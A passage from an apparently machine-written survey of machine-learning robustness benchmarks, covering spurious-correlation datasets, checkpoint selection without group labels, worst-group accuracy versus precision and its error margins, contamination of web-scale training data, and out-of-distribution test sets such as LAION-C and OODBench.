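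For the third test, Bell and colleagues compared each dataset with every other dataset, plotting the correlation between their scores against the difference in their K. The last column below shows how fast the correlation falls as that difference grows, so a dataset fails if its value is near zero.

| Dataset | Mutual information | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Fall in agreement per unit of K |
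|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.06 | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | below 0.001 | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 0.37 | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 0.37 | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 0.02 | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Coloured digits | – | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs Plants | 0.37 | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.09 | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
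| ImageNetBG | – | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | 0.03 | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

NICO++ has the lowest K of all, −0.47. ImageNetBG failed all three tests, while MultiNLI and Animals vs Plants failed only the third.

ImageNetBG has no attribute labels, so its "groups" are its nine classes, and a change of background that hurts every class equally does not show up as a difference between groups. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy fell from 96.3% on the original images of the nine classes to 75.6% when the objects had random backgrounds. The dataset may still show whether a model relies on backgrounds, even if it cannot rank methods by how well they handle rare groups.

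The conclusion about MultiNLI is less certain, because its failure on the third test depends on differences in K between it and the other datasets, nearly all of which contain images. Bell and colleagues themselves warn that K values from ResNet-50 and BERT are not comparable, and they leave CivilComments out of a later experiment for this reason.

K seems to measure how much a dataset's worst group gains from reweighting, whatever the reason, which is broader than Bell and colleagues' description of it as "task difficulty due to spurious correlation". In CheXpert, the attributes are almost independent of the label, so they can hardly serve as a shortcut, but K is slightly higher than in Waterbirds. About 90% of CheXpert's examples belong to one class, and weighting by group size also corrects that imbalance.

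### Choosing a method by the most similar dataset

Bell and colleagues recommend that developers with a new dataset compute its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K and use the method that did best there. They tried this on Dollar Street, which has photographs of household objects from around the world, with 42 classes and geographic regions as the groups. The closest benchmark was NICO++, where focal loss did best. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies well. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 59.25% on Dollar Street, compared with 58.65% for the method with the best average over all benchmarks and 58.81% for the method with the best average over the valid ones.

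A gain of 0.6 points could easily be chance. Bell and colleagues repeated the exercise with seven of the benchmarks, treating each in turn as the new dataset. They report that the closest benchmark gave the best result in five of the eight cases, but one of the five, NICO++, is a tie. On MetaShift, using the closest benchmark scored 7.7 points lower than averaging over the valid benchmarks. The mean worst-group accuracy over all eight cases was 71.8% with the closest benchmark, 72.3% with the average over valid benchmarks and 71.5% with the average over all benchmarks. Discarding the invalid benchmarks therefore has slightly better support than matching by K.

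K also requires group labels, because the reweighted network needs the group sizes, and errors in those labels make K less reliable. A developer with good group labels could instead compare a few methods directly on validation data, although K needs only two training runs. K may be more useful for diagnosis. Dollar Street's low K suggests that spurious correlations are not the main reason for its differences between regions, and Bell and colleagues question whether methods designed to counter such correlations are the right remedy there. They also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, whatever its validity, because its binary gender labels are annotators' judgements of people's appearance.

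### Newer datasets and pre-trained models

Some newer datasets are harder versions of the old ones. In Waterbirds-100%, every training bird has the matching background, so two of the four groups are absent. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* reports that ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 64.9% on the standard version and 46.4% on this one. UrbanCars has two spurious features, the background and a second object, which combine with the label to form eight groups. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested methods for removing spurious features from the outputs of pre-trained models. On UrbanCars, every method that got its attribute from a language model did worse than a linear classifier with no correction.

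A pre-trained model can also get a low worst-group score on Waterbirds without having learned from its skewed training set. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that CLIP, a model pre-trained to match images with captions, scored 75.3% on average and 47.2% on the worst group without any further training. CLIP's failures must therefore have another source, such as associations in its pre-training data or errors in the Waterbirds labels.

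Even on a single dataset, the ranking of methods can depend on the final classification step. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, the method PRISM beat FairerCLIP on Waterbirds by 3.9 points of worst-group accuracy when the classifier was a trained linear layer, but FairerCLIP led by 9.5 points when the classifier was a rule based on cosine similarity.

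## Choosing a metric and a final model when groups are unlabelled

A training run yields a series of checkpoints, copies of the network saved at intervals, and developers usually repeat the run with different hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. The rule they use to choose one of these networks can affect worst-group accuracy as much as the training algorithm does. When Yang and colleagues ran SubpopBench without group labels, replacing ERM with the best algorithm (DFR) raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 7.5 points on nine of the datasets. On the same nine, choosing checkpoints by worst-class accuracy instead of overall accuracy raised it by an average of 7.7 points. These averages omit three datasets whose scores differ between the published tables. On CivilComments, choosing by worst-class accuracy added 10.5 points and the best algorithm added 5.4.

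Hyperparameters also affect worst-group accuracy. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) reports that worst-group accuracy differed between the best and worst settings of its method by about 10 points on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 25 on UrbanCars.

### Three settings for group labels

Methods differ in the group labels they need. In the first setting, both the training and validation data have group labels. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues use to train on the worst-group objective, needs a group label for every training example.

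In the second setting, only the validation data have group labels. *Just Train Twice* (2021) adopts this setting because labelling a whole training set is expensive. It trains a network, gives more weight to the examples that network got wrong, and trains again. It tunes the hyperparameters on a small validation set with group labels. In the third setting, there are no group labels, so Group DRO can only balance the classes.

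A method that trains without group labels may still depend on them for model selection. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every method's final checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, including methods trained without group labels. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports that many methods that infer the groups themselves did worse than ERM on CelebA when checkpoints were selected by average validation accuracy.

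In SubpopBench, Group DRO reached a WGA of 89.0% on CelebA with group labels in both the training and validation sets, and 68.3% with labels in neither. The missing training labels don't account for all of that drop, because with labels in both sets, Yang and colleagues chose models by their WGA on the test set to find each algorithm's best possible performance. ERM doesn't use group labels in training, but its WGA still fell from 62.6% to 57.6%, so about 5 of the 21 points Group DRO lost may be due to model selection.

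Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProME* that a checkpoint with a poor WGA can contain good features, which a new last layer would use better. A developer who plans to refit the last layer should therefore refit it for every checkpoint before comparing them.

### Selecting by worst-class accuracy

Yang and colleagues tested rules that use validation scores, but no group labels, to select a checkpoint from each training run. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy (WGA) each rule lost on the test data compared with an oracle, which selects the run's best checkpoint using the test results. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the class accuracies.

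| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift | Mean of six datasets | Mean of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Smallest gap between class accuracies | 6.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Highest AUC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 3.2 | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 | 10.2 |

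Overall accuracy looks worse as a selection metric on the six datasets that Yang and colleagues chose as representative than on the full twelve. Worst-class accuracy has the smallest average loss on both sets. Choosing the model with the smallest gap between classes lost 27.2 points on NICO++, probably because a network that is equally poor on every class has a small gap.

Some of the loss would remain even with group labels, because the oracle selects on the test data and so also benefits from checkpoints that did well there by luck. On ImageNetBG and Living17, the groups are the classes, so worst-class accuracy equals WGA, and the rule still lost 0.7 and 1.6 points.

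### Why it works, and a dataset where it fails

The accuracy on a class y is a weighted average of the accuracies on its groups:

A_y = Σ_a P(a | y) A_(y,a)

where P(a | y) is the share of the class that has attribute a. An average is never below its smallest member, so WGA cannot exceed worst-class accuracy. A low worst-class accuracy therefore proves that some group does badly, but a high one does not prove that every group does well.

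The rule is most useful when the worst group belongs to a rare class. Blond men make up about 1% of the CelebA training images but 6% of the blond ones, so their errors affect accuracy on the blond class almost seven times as much as overall accuracy. A network that seldom predicts "blond" also misclassifies many blond women, so a checkpoint that predicts it more often is likely to be more accurate on both groups.

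The results mostly fit this explanation. Worst-class accuracy beat overall accuracy by 30.5 points on CheXpert, 19.8 on MIMICNotes and 13.6 on CelebA, where one class makes up 85% to 90% of the data. On MetaShift and MultiNLI, whose classes are about equally large, the gains were only 0.4 and 1.8 points. CXRMultisite is an exception, since fewer than 2% of its patients have pneumonia but the gain was only 1.3 points, perhaps because the hospital shortcut hides the worst group within its class.

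The rule lost only 0.8 points on Waterbirds, partly because the validation set is balanced. Waterbirds on land count for half of their class's accuracy in that set, compared with 5% in a set with the training proportions. According to Hill and colleagues, the held-out data in the other three standard datasets have the same distribution as the training data.

Worst-class accuracy fails if the classes are equally large and the shortcut affects them equally. The 95/90 example is such a case if the validation data have the same skew as the training data. If the spurious feature is the ground under a cow or camel and the core feature is the animal's shape, a network that classifies by the ground scores 95% on each class, and one that classifies by shape scores 90%. Selecting by either worst-class or overall accuracy therefore favours the first network, although its worst-group accuracy is 0% and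 the second's is 90%.

Inferred groups might help here. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) clusters the training images by visual features, assigns the validation images to the same clusters and selects the model by its accuracy on the worst pseudo-group. This would expose the network that relies on the ground if the clusters separated grass from sand, because the cows on sand would form their own pseudo-group, but not if the clusters separated close-ups from distant shots.

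### Higher worst-group accuracy, lower precision

A doctor reading a model's output needs to know how often a prediction of "ill" is correct, which WGA does not measure. This is the precision of the class, its true positives divided by all predictions of that class. Worst-case precision is the lowest precision of any class. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher WGA tended to have lower worst-case precision, and they call this trade-off fundamental.

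In a hypothetical example, two networks classify the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, and the groups are the two classes, ill and healthy.

| | A predicts "ill" | A predicts "healthy" | B predicts "ill" | B predicts "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ill patients | 50 | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| 900 healthy patients | 45 | 855 | 180 | 720 |

Network A has a WGA of 50%, and 50 of its 95 alarms are correct, a precision of 53%. Network B has a WGA of 80%, but only 80 of its 260 alarms are correct, or 31%. B finds 30 more ill patients at the price of 135 more false alarms, because even a modest error rate among 900 healthy people outnumbers the patients who are ill. In general,

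precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of patients who are ill, r is the share of ill patients that the network finds and f is the share of healthy patients that it wrongly flags. If half of the patients were ill, B's precision would be 80%. WGA stays the same when the mix of groups changes, but precision does not, so a hospital has to calculate it for its own patients.

B may still be the better network for screening, where a false alarm leads to a second test and a missed illness may be fatal. In CheXpert, however, the rare class is "No Finding", about a tenth of the X-rays, so wrongly predicting the rare class means missing an illness. With group labels available, Group DRO raised WGA from ERM's 50.2% to 74.5%, but worst-case precision fell from 37.6% to 28.3%. More than 70% of the patients the Group DRO network cleared were ill. The published averages imply that the number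 of ill people wrongly cleared per 1,000 patients rose from roughly 90 to 190. Choosing between these two networks by WGA would therefore favour the one that misses about twice as many illnesses. The developer of a diagnostic model has to decide how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm, set the decision threshold accordingly and report precision alongside WGA.

A network that separates the classes better can improve both worst-group accuracy (WGA) and worst-case precision, so "fundamental" is too strong a word for the trade-off between them. On Waterbirds, DFR raised WGA from 69.1% to 91.0%, worst-case precision from 60.7% to 77.5%, and AUC from 91.0% to 97.4%. On CelebA, Group DRO raised WGA from 62.6% to 89.0%, but precision fell from 76.4% to 61.5% and AUC hardly changed (98.4% and 98.1%). The CelebA network apparently became more likely to predict "blond" without getting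 better at recognising blond hair.

High worst-group accuracy (WGA) does not make a model's stated confidence reliable. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, studied prediction sets, which list several possible labels and should contain the true one at a stated rate. With a single confidence threshold for all groups, an ordinary model's sets contained the true label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of those in the worst group. Using a separate threshold for each group closed most of the gap under every training method they tried, and the choice of training method mattered much less. However, setting those thresholds requires group labels.

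### The margin of error

WGA depends on a single group, often the smallest. CelebA contains 1,749 blond men according to Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, and 1,387 of them are in the training set, which leaves about 180 for the test set. Suppose that a network classifies 160 of those 180 correctly, for a WGA of 88.9%. The Wilson score interval, which *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing performance on subgroups, uses for accuracy, is

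[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of images and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 83.5% to 92.7%. The eight best algorithms on CelebA in SubpopBench, with group labels available, scored between 86.5% and 90.4%, so all of them fall inside the interval for this one network.

The error margins that papers report usually leave out this uncertainty. Yang and colleagues give DFR's WGA on CelebA as 90.4 ± 0.1, but the 0.1 is the variation between three random seeds, all tested on the same images. Testing two networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise, since the same hard images affect both scores, but if their predictions differ on 20 of the 180, the difference between their scores still has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

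The simpler textbook interval, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), can be badly wrong for small groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that this interval underestimates the variance when the measured proportion is close to 0 or 1. If a network gets 20 out of 20 images right, the textbook interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

Having more groups also tends to lower measured WGA, because the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be low by chance. NICO++ has 360 groups with at most 50 test images each. If a network's true accuracy were 84% on every group, and each group had 50 images, its measured WGA would average only about 67%. ERM's measured WGA on NICO++ was 37.6%, and its average accuracy was 84.5%. Its true accuracy therefore does differ between groups, but a substantial part of the gap between those two figures would appear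 even if it did not.

The same noise affects selection on validation data. With two validation examples per minority group, as in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so many candidates will tie. Mussard and colleagues propose selecting by the average accuracy on the three worst groups instead of by WGA. They tested this on photographs repainted in various styles, where each combination of subject and style is a group. Their training method discards examples until all groups are equally large. With 64 groups, the new rule gave a higher test WGA than selecting by WGA on five of six datasets. The largest gain was on bird pictures, from 84.2% to 94.2%. With 16 groups, it did better on only three of the six.

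## Datasets that test unfamiliar domains, and what web-scale training did to them

Tests of domain shift do not need the attribute labels that rare-group benchmarks require, but the test domain has to be absent from the training data. This was easy to arrange when most image models trained on ImageNet, whose 1.28 million training images are nearly all photographs. A model trained on hundreds of millions of web images may have seen almost any style.

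### What each dataset holds out

In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) sort image datasets by what changes between training and test, such as style, background or location. They note that most datasets cover only one kind of change. The table lists the main dataset families.

| Dataset | What is new in the test data | Size |
|---|---|---|
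| ImageNet-V2 | nothing by design: new photographs, collected in nearly the same way | 10,000 images |
| ImageNet-C | noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts, each at five strengths | altered copies of ImageNet's validation images |
| ImageNet-A | photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 finds them hard | 7,500 images |
| ObjectNet | unusual viewpoints and positions | 18,574 images in ImageNet classes |
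| ImageNet-R | artistic renditions, such as paintings and sculptures | 30,000 images |
| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white sketches | 50,889 images |
| PACS | one of four styles: photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | 9,991 images, 7 classes |
| DomainNet | one of six styles, including clip art, infographics and quick drawings | 586,575 images, 345 classes |
| BREEDS | kinds of animal or object missing from training | four tasks made from ImageNet |
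| WILDS | hospitals, cameras, countries, users and others | ten datasets, 6,515 to 539,502 examples |

ImageNet-V2 is the mildest of these tests. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that models score slightly lower on it than on the original test set, although in theory the two should not differ. PACS and DomainNet come with their own training data, and researchers train models on some of the styles and test them on a style they left out.

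For BREEDS, Santurkar and colleagues merged ImageNet's classes into broader ones and gave each broad class different subclasses in training and test, as in the example of Poodles and Dalmatians. ImageNet's labels come from WordNet, a dictionary hierarchy that groups words by meaning and so puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings". The researchers therefore rearranged the hierarchy by appearance. The Living-17 task has 17 broad classes, such as "ape" and "bear", with four subclasses each, and Entity-13 has 13 broader ones, such as "mammal", with 20 each.

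Ordinary networks usually lost more than 30% of their accuracy on the new subclasses. Paid annotators saw examples of two unnamed classes, then sorted images between them. They lost little accuracy on the new subclasses, so the task remains solvable. On the same two-way task, the best network did better than the annotators on familiar subclasses but worse on new ones.

WILDS uses data from fields where distribution shifts cause practical problems. In one of its datasets, a model is trained to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another. In a second, it must identify animals in photos from camera traps at locations not seen in training. The satellite image dataset combines shifts across time and region. Its test images are from later years than the training images, and the score is the accuracy in the worst region. Koh and colleagues describe a model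 with 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

Koh and colleagues included only shifts that substantially reduced accuracy in WILDS. They left out, among others, driving scenes from new locations and restaurant reviews by new users, where they found no such drop. WILDS can therefore test whether a method helps when a shift reduces accuracy, but it cannot measure how often moving to a new hospital or a new user reduces it.

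### Pre-training on ImageNet already leaks

Most multi-domain datasets are too small to train a deep network from scratch, so researchers usually start from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, which contains over a million labelled photographs. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, argue that this pre-training leaks information about any test domain that consists of photographs.

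They took a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, trained it on three of the four PACS styles and tested it on the fourth. They either fitted only a new last layer, so that all the features came from ImageNet, or updated the whole network. The last column of the table gives the Fréchet inception distance between the test style and ImageNet. This distance compares two sets of images by their features in a neural network and is lower for more similar sets.

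| Test style | Last layer only | Whole network | Distance from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 97.7% | 97.4% | 104 |
| Art painting | 71.8% | 86.1% | 128 |
| Cartoon | 53.8% | 80.4% | 149 |
| Sketch | 45.9% | 77.1% | 210 |

Updating the whole network, rather than only the last layer, should help if accuracy on the new style depends on what the network learned from the other three. It raised accuracy by 31 points on sketches but did not raise it on photographs. On OfficeHome, a similar dataset with 65 classes, fitting only the last layer gave higher average accuracy (67.9%) than updating the whole network (65.5%).

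Yu and colleagues mention another possible explanation, which is that updating the whole network can damage good pre-trained features. That damage should be worst when the test domain is very different from the training data. In PACS, however, the whole-network version gained most on the style furthest from ImageNet, which fits the leakage explanation better.

The choice of pre-training also changed which algorithms looked good. Yu and colleagues compared ten of them again, starting from networks pre-trained on ImageNet images without labels. With ResNet-50, Fishr fell from third place to eighth, RSC rose from seventh to second, and SWAD, a form of weight averaging, stayed first. Rankings from label-free pre-training also agreed better with those from training from scratch, with rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.60 for two architectures, compared with 0.26 for labelled pre-training. However,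 the exact places mean little, because a rank correlation over ten algorithms has a standard error of about 0.3, and Fishr finished only 0.3 points of accuracy behind ERM.

This problem affects BREEDS even more. Every subclass it holds out is an ImageNet class, so a network pre-trained on all of ImageNet has already learned from labelled images of those subclasses, such as Dalmatians. The Living-17 scores in SubpopBench therefore measure accuracy on unseen subclasses only if the pre-training data left those subclasses out.

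### Near-duplicates of the test images

Training on web images made contamination a much larger problem. CLIP, which learned to match web images with their captions, can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. It did better than ImageNet-trained networks on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and earlier work had traced this advantage to its training data. But the web contains many drawings, including some from these test sets. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with only 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set.

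CLIP's accuracy was 69% on sketches with an almost identical image in the training data and 35% on sketches with no close match. Some of this difference may arise because unusual sketches are harder to recognise anyway. To find out how much the similar images contributed, the researchers removed them and trained CLIP again. They measured similarity, s, by the cosine between two images' representations in an existing CLIP model, and removed a web image x if, for any test image t,

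s(t, x) > max_z s(t, z)

where z runs over ImageNet's training images. After this pruning, the web data contained nothing closer to a test image than ImageNet did. Pruning for six test sets at once removed about 12 million of 200 million images.

CLIP's accuracy fell only slightly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches to the test images could not explain its performance and that some other property of the web data must be responsible.

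### Training without any drawings

One such property is that the pruned data still contained millions of drawings, from which a model can learn what drawings look like even if none of them resembles a particular test image. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, call this domain contamination, meaning that the training data include the domain the test is meant to hold out, even if they include none of the test images. Several of them had also worked on the 2023 study, and the new results overturned their earlier interpretation of it.

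The team first needed a way to recognise drawings among 200 million images. One member sorted 19,000 random web images by hand into three categories. Natural images had fine texture and were mostly photographs. Renditions were sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture. Ambiguous images mixed the two or were mainly text. The team trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images and used the rest to set and check the thresholds. They valued purity over completeness, so they required 98% precision on the validation images. At that threshold, the classifiers found only 44% of the natural images and 41% of the renditions in a separate test.

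This produced two collections, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. By this strict count, at least 7.9% of the web images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. The pruned data from 2023 still held about 12 million renditions, roughly three quarters of the number before pruning.

The test sets also contained images from the wrong domains. In hand-labelled samples of 1,000 images, 10% of DomainNet's paintings were natural images and 11% of its photographs were renditions. The researchers therefore used the same classifiers to make cleaned versions of the test sets. These classifiers can overestimate contamination. At their ordinary thresholds, they classified almost 10% of ImageNet-R as natural images, compared with 2% in the hand-labelled sample.

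In the main experiment, the researchers trained the same small CLIP model from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. One was LAION-Natural, and another was a random sample of the web data. In two more, they replaced 13 or 16 million natural images with renditions. The table gives average accuracy over five natural and seven rendition test sets.

| Training images | Natural, original tests | Renditions, original tests | Natural, cleaned tests | Renditions, cleaned tests |
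|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million renditions, rest natural | 37.3% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million renditions, rest natural | 36.9% | 41.5% | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random web sample | 37.6% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP scored 17.8% on the cleaned rendition tests when trained only on natural images and 39.6% when trained on a random web sample of the same size. The first model scored lower on renditions even though it was slightly better on natural images. The original tests understated this gap because some of their supposed renditions were natural images, which helped the model trained only on natural images.

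The mixed training sets show that improving on drawings does not require the many ambiguous images in a random web sample, though those images might also help. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions raised accuracy on renditions to 40.8% and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a percentage point. But the researchers did not match the two collections by subject, so part of the gain may come from objects that people draw more often than they photograph.

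These results explain why pruning near-copies of the test images changed so little in 2023. The near-copies hardly matter while millions of other drawings remain in the training data. In the comparison between natural images and the random sample, more than half of CLIP's accuracy on renditions depended on images missing from the natural collection. The same was true of its effective robustness, which dropped on renditions but stayed the same on natural images.

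Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization", but their own results show that this is too strong. The smallest of the rendition tests has about 200 classes, so guessing would score at most 0.5%, yet a model trained on almost no drawings scored 17.8%. It transferred a good deal from photographs to drawings, though much less than CLIP's published scores suggest.

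Larger training sets may not close the gap. When the researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 to 57 million images, the model trained on natural images consistently reached only about 40% of the other model's accuracy on most rendition tests. They expect the same at larger scales, but the original CLIP and its successors trained on many times more data than the largest set in this comparison.

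A developer who wants a model to handle both natural images and renditions can add renditions to the training data. To find out how many to add, the researchers varied the ratio of renditions to natural images while keeping the total fixed. Their paper gives two different ranges for the best ratio, 1:3 to 1:1 in the text and 1:1 to 3:1 in a caption, both of which include an even split. The results in the table above don't show which range is right, because the researchers ran out of renditions at a ratio of about 1:2.6, where average accuracy was still rising slightly.

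The best ratio also depends on weighting both kinds of image equally, so a developer whose users mostly submit photographs needs fewer drawings. In a second experiment, the researchers added renditions to fixed sets of natural images, and the models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on drawings. Models evidently learn features from natural images that also help with drawings, but adding a small number of drawings raised accuracy on drawings more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

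### Distortions that the web should not contain

Filtering and retraining are impractical for anyone who only wants to test a finished model, and many developers do not publish their training data. Li and colleagues took the opposite approach and made test images that the web is unlikely to contain. ImageNet-C no longer serves this purpose, since blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common online. Their replacement, LAION-C, has six artificial distortions:

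- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each a different image of similar colour.
- Vertical lines redraws it as short, bent line segments.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colours.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes covers it with circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with patches from other images.

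Each distortion has five strengths. The pictures come from ImageNet's validation set and belong to 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", with 273 pictures per class.

The researchers tested 58 vision models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 19 students. The students sat in a darkened laboratory, saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. They completed 11,400 trials. The table compares the students with GPT-4o and with EVA-G, a large vision model that had the best overall score.

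| Distortion | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Best human | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 42.8% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | 53.6% | 45.4% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 70.8% | 65.1% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 97.2% | 80.1% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 54.2% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 36.5% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Mean | 67.5% | 54.1% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

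EVA-G beat the best humans by 12 points on average. If anything, the comparison favours the humans, because each student saw only two of the distortions and the "best human" score combines the best student's result on each. But EVA-G's lead comes entirely from uneven brightness and covered objects. The best students beat it on the three distortions that break up the whole picture, so a different selection of distortions could have produced a different winner.

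The models may also succeed for reasons that would not help elsewhere. At the greatest strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models identify it from the visible background. The models and the students tended to fail on different pictures. Agreement between their errors was no higher than about 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

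Li and colleagues estimated how unfamiliar LAION-C is to web-trained models by calculating its Fréchet inception distance from the LAION images, which was about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also treat low scores as evidence of unfamiliarity, but this argument is weaker because a distortion can also make an image hard by destroying the information in it.

A further experiment makes that explanation unlikely for most of the images. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one large model on other ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions, and its mean accuracy rose from 57% to 88%. Most of the distorted images therefore still contained enough information to classify them, and the model had lacked experience with the distortions. LAION-C would also lose its value if its images entered the training data of future models. The researchers ask developers not to train on it, but the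 dataset is public.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 50.2%, date from 2024 and are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's leading models would do.

### Choosing test images by what models get wrong

Deciding what counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) is also difficult for models that answer questions about images, because they have no fixed list of classes and their training data are often secret. For *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) used the failures of two older models that relate images to text, CLIP and BLIP-2. They took labelled images of everyday scenes and city streets from four existing datasets and checked how well each model matched an image with the name of every object in it. If the match was very weak, or if a wrong name matched better, they counted the object as OOD for that model. Objects that were OOD for both models are the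 "hard" items, and those that were OOD for only one are the "simple" items. The researchers also inspected samples by hand.

The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items. Questions about whether an image contains a certain object are matched with questions about whether it does not, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. GPT-4o scored 92.0% on ordinary items, 73.4% on simple ones and 65.1% on hard ones, and Gemini scored 91.1%, 71.8% and 63.5%. The eight open models also lost accuracy, and several missed many more of the objects that were present.

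Lin and colleagues call these objects out-of-distribution because training puts little emphasis on things that are marginal to a scene or have an unusual form. But their method selects objects that are hard for CLIP. A distant, half-hidden car in a street scene may be hard for CLIP to match with the word "car", even though web images contain many such cars. ImageNet-A has the same weakness, since its photographs were chosen for being hard for ResNet-50.

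For models with secret training data, the argument that the items are OOD rests on the drop in accuracy, which would also occur if the items were merely difficult. Lin and colleagues found that replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with similar models to select the items changed the accuracy of four tested models by about two points at most. This makes it less likely that the items reflect a quirk of CLIP, but the same result would be expected if the pictures were hard for every model.

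OODBench is therefore more useful for testing whether a model notices inconspicuous objects, which matters for a self-driving car, than for measuring generalisation to new domains. The effect of asking for step-by-step reasoning varied between models. It raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard items from 63.5% to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the ordinary items from 92.0% to 78.1%. All ten models are from older generations, so these results may not hold for current models.

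## Predicting accuracy under shift from ordinary test accuracy

Developers often have no labelled data from the hospital or country where a model will work, but they can always measure its accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. Two large studies of image classifiers found that this ordinary accuracy predicts OOD accuracy well on many datasets. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models, and Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models on several datasets. When both teams plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy, the points for many shifts lay close to a single line below the diagonal where the two accuracies would be equal, so the models lost accuracy by a predictable amount.

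### The line and the probit scale

The line is straight only on stretched axes, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Miller and colleagues use the probit transform, Φ⁻¹. The function Φ(z) gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into the matching z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The transform stretches the top of the scale, where gains are hard to make: the step from 50% to 55% has a length of 0.13, and the step from 94% to 99% has a length of 0.77. The relation is then

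Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b

with a slope a and an offset b that depend on the two datasets. Taori and colleagues use log-odds instead, which stretch the scale in a similar way. The table shows how well a line fits in some of Miller and colleagues' experiments, where an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training data | Test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, collected in nearly the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
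| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
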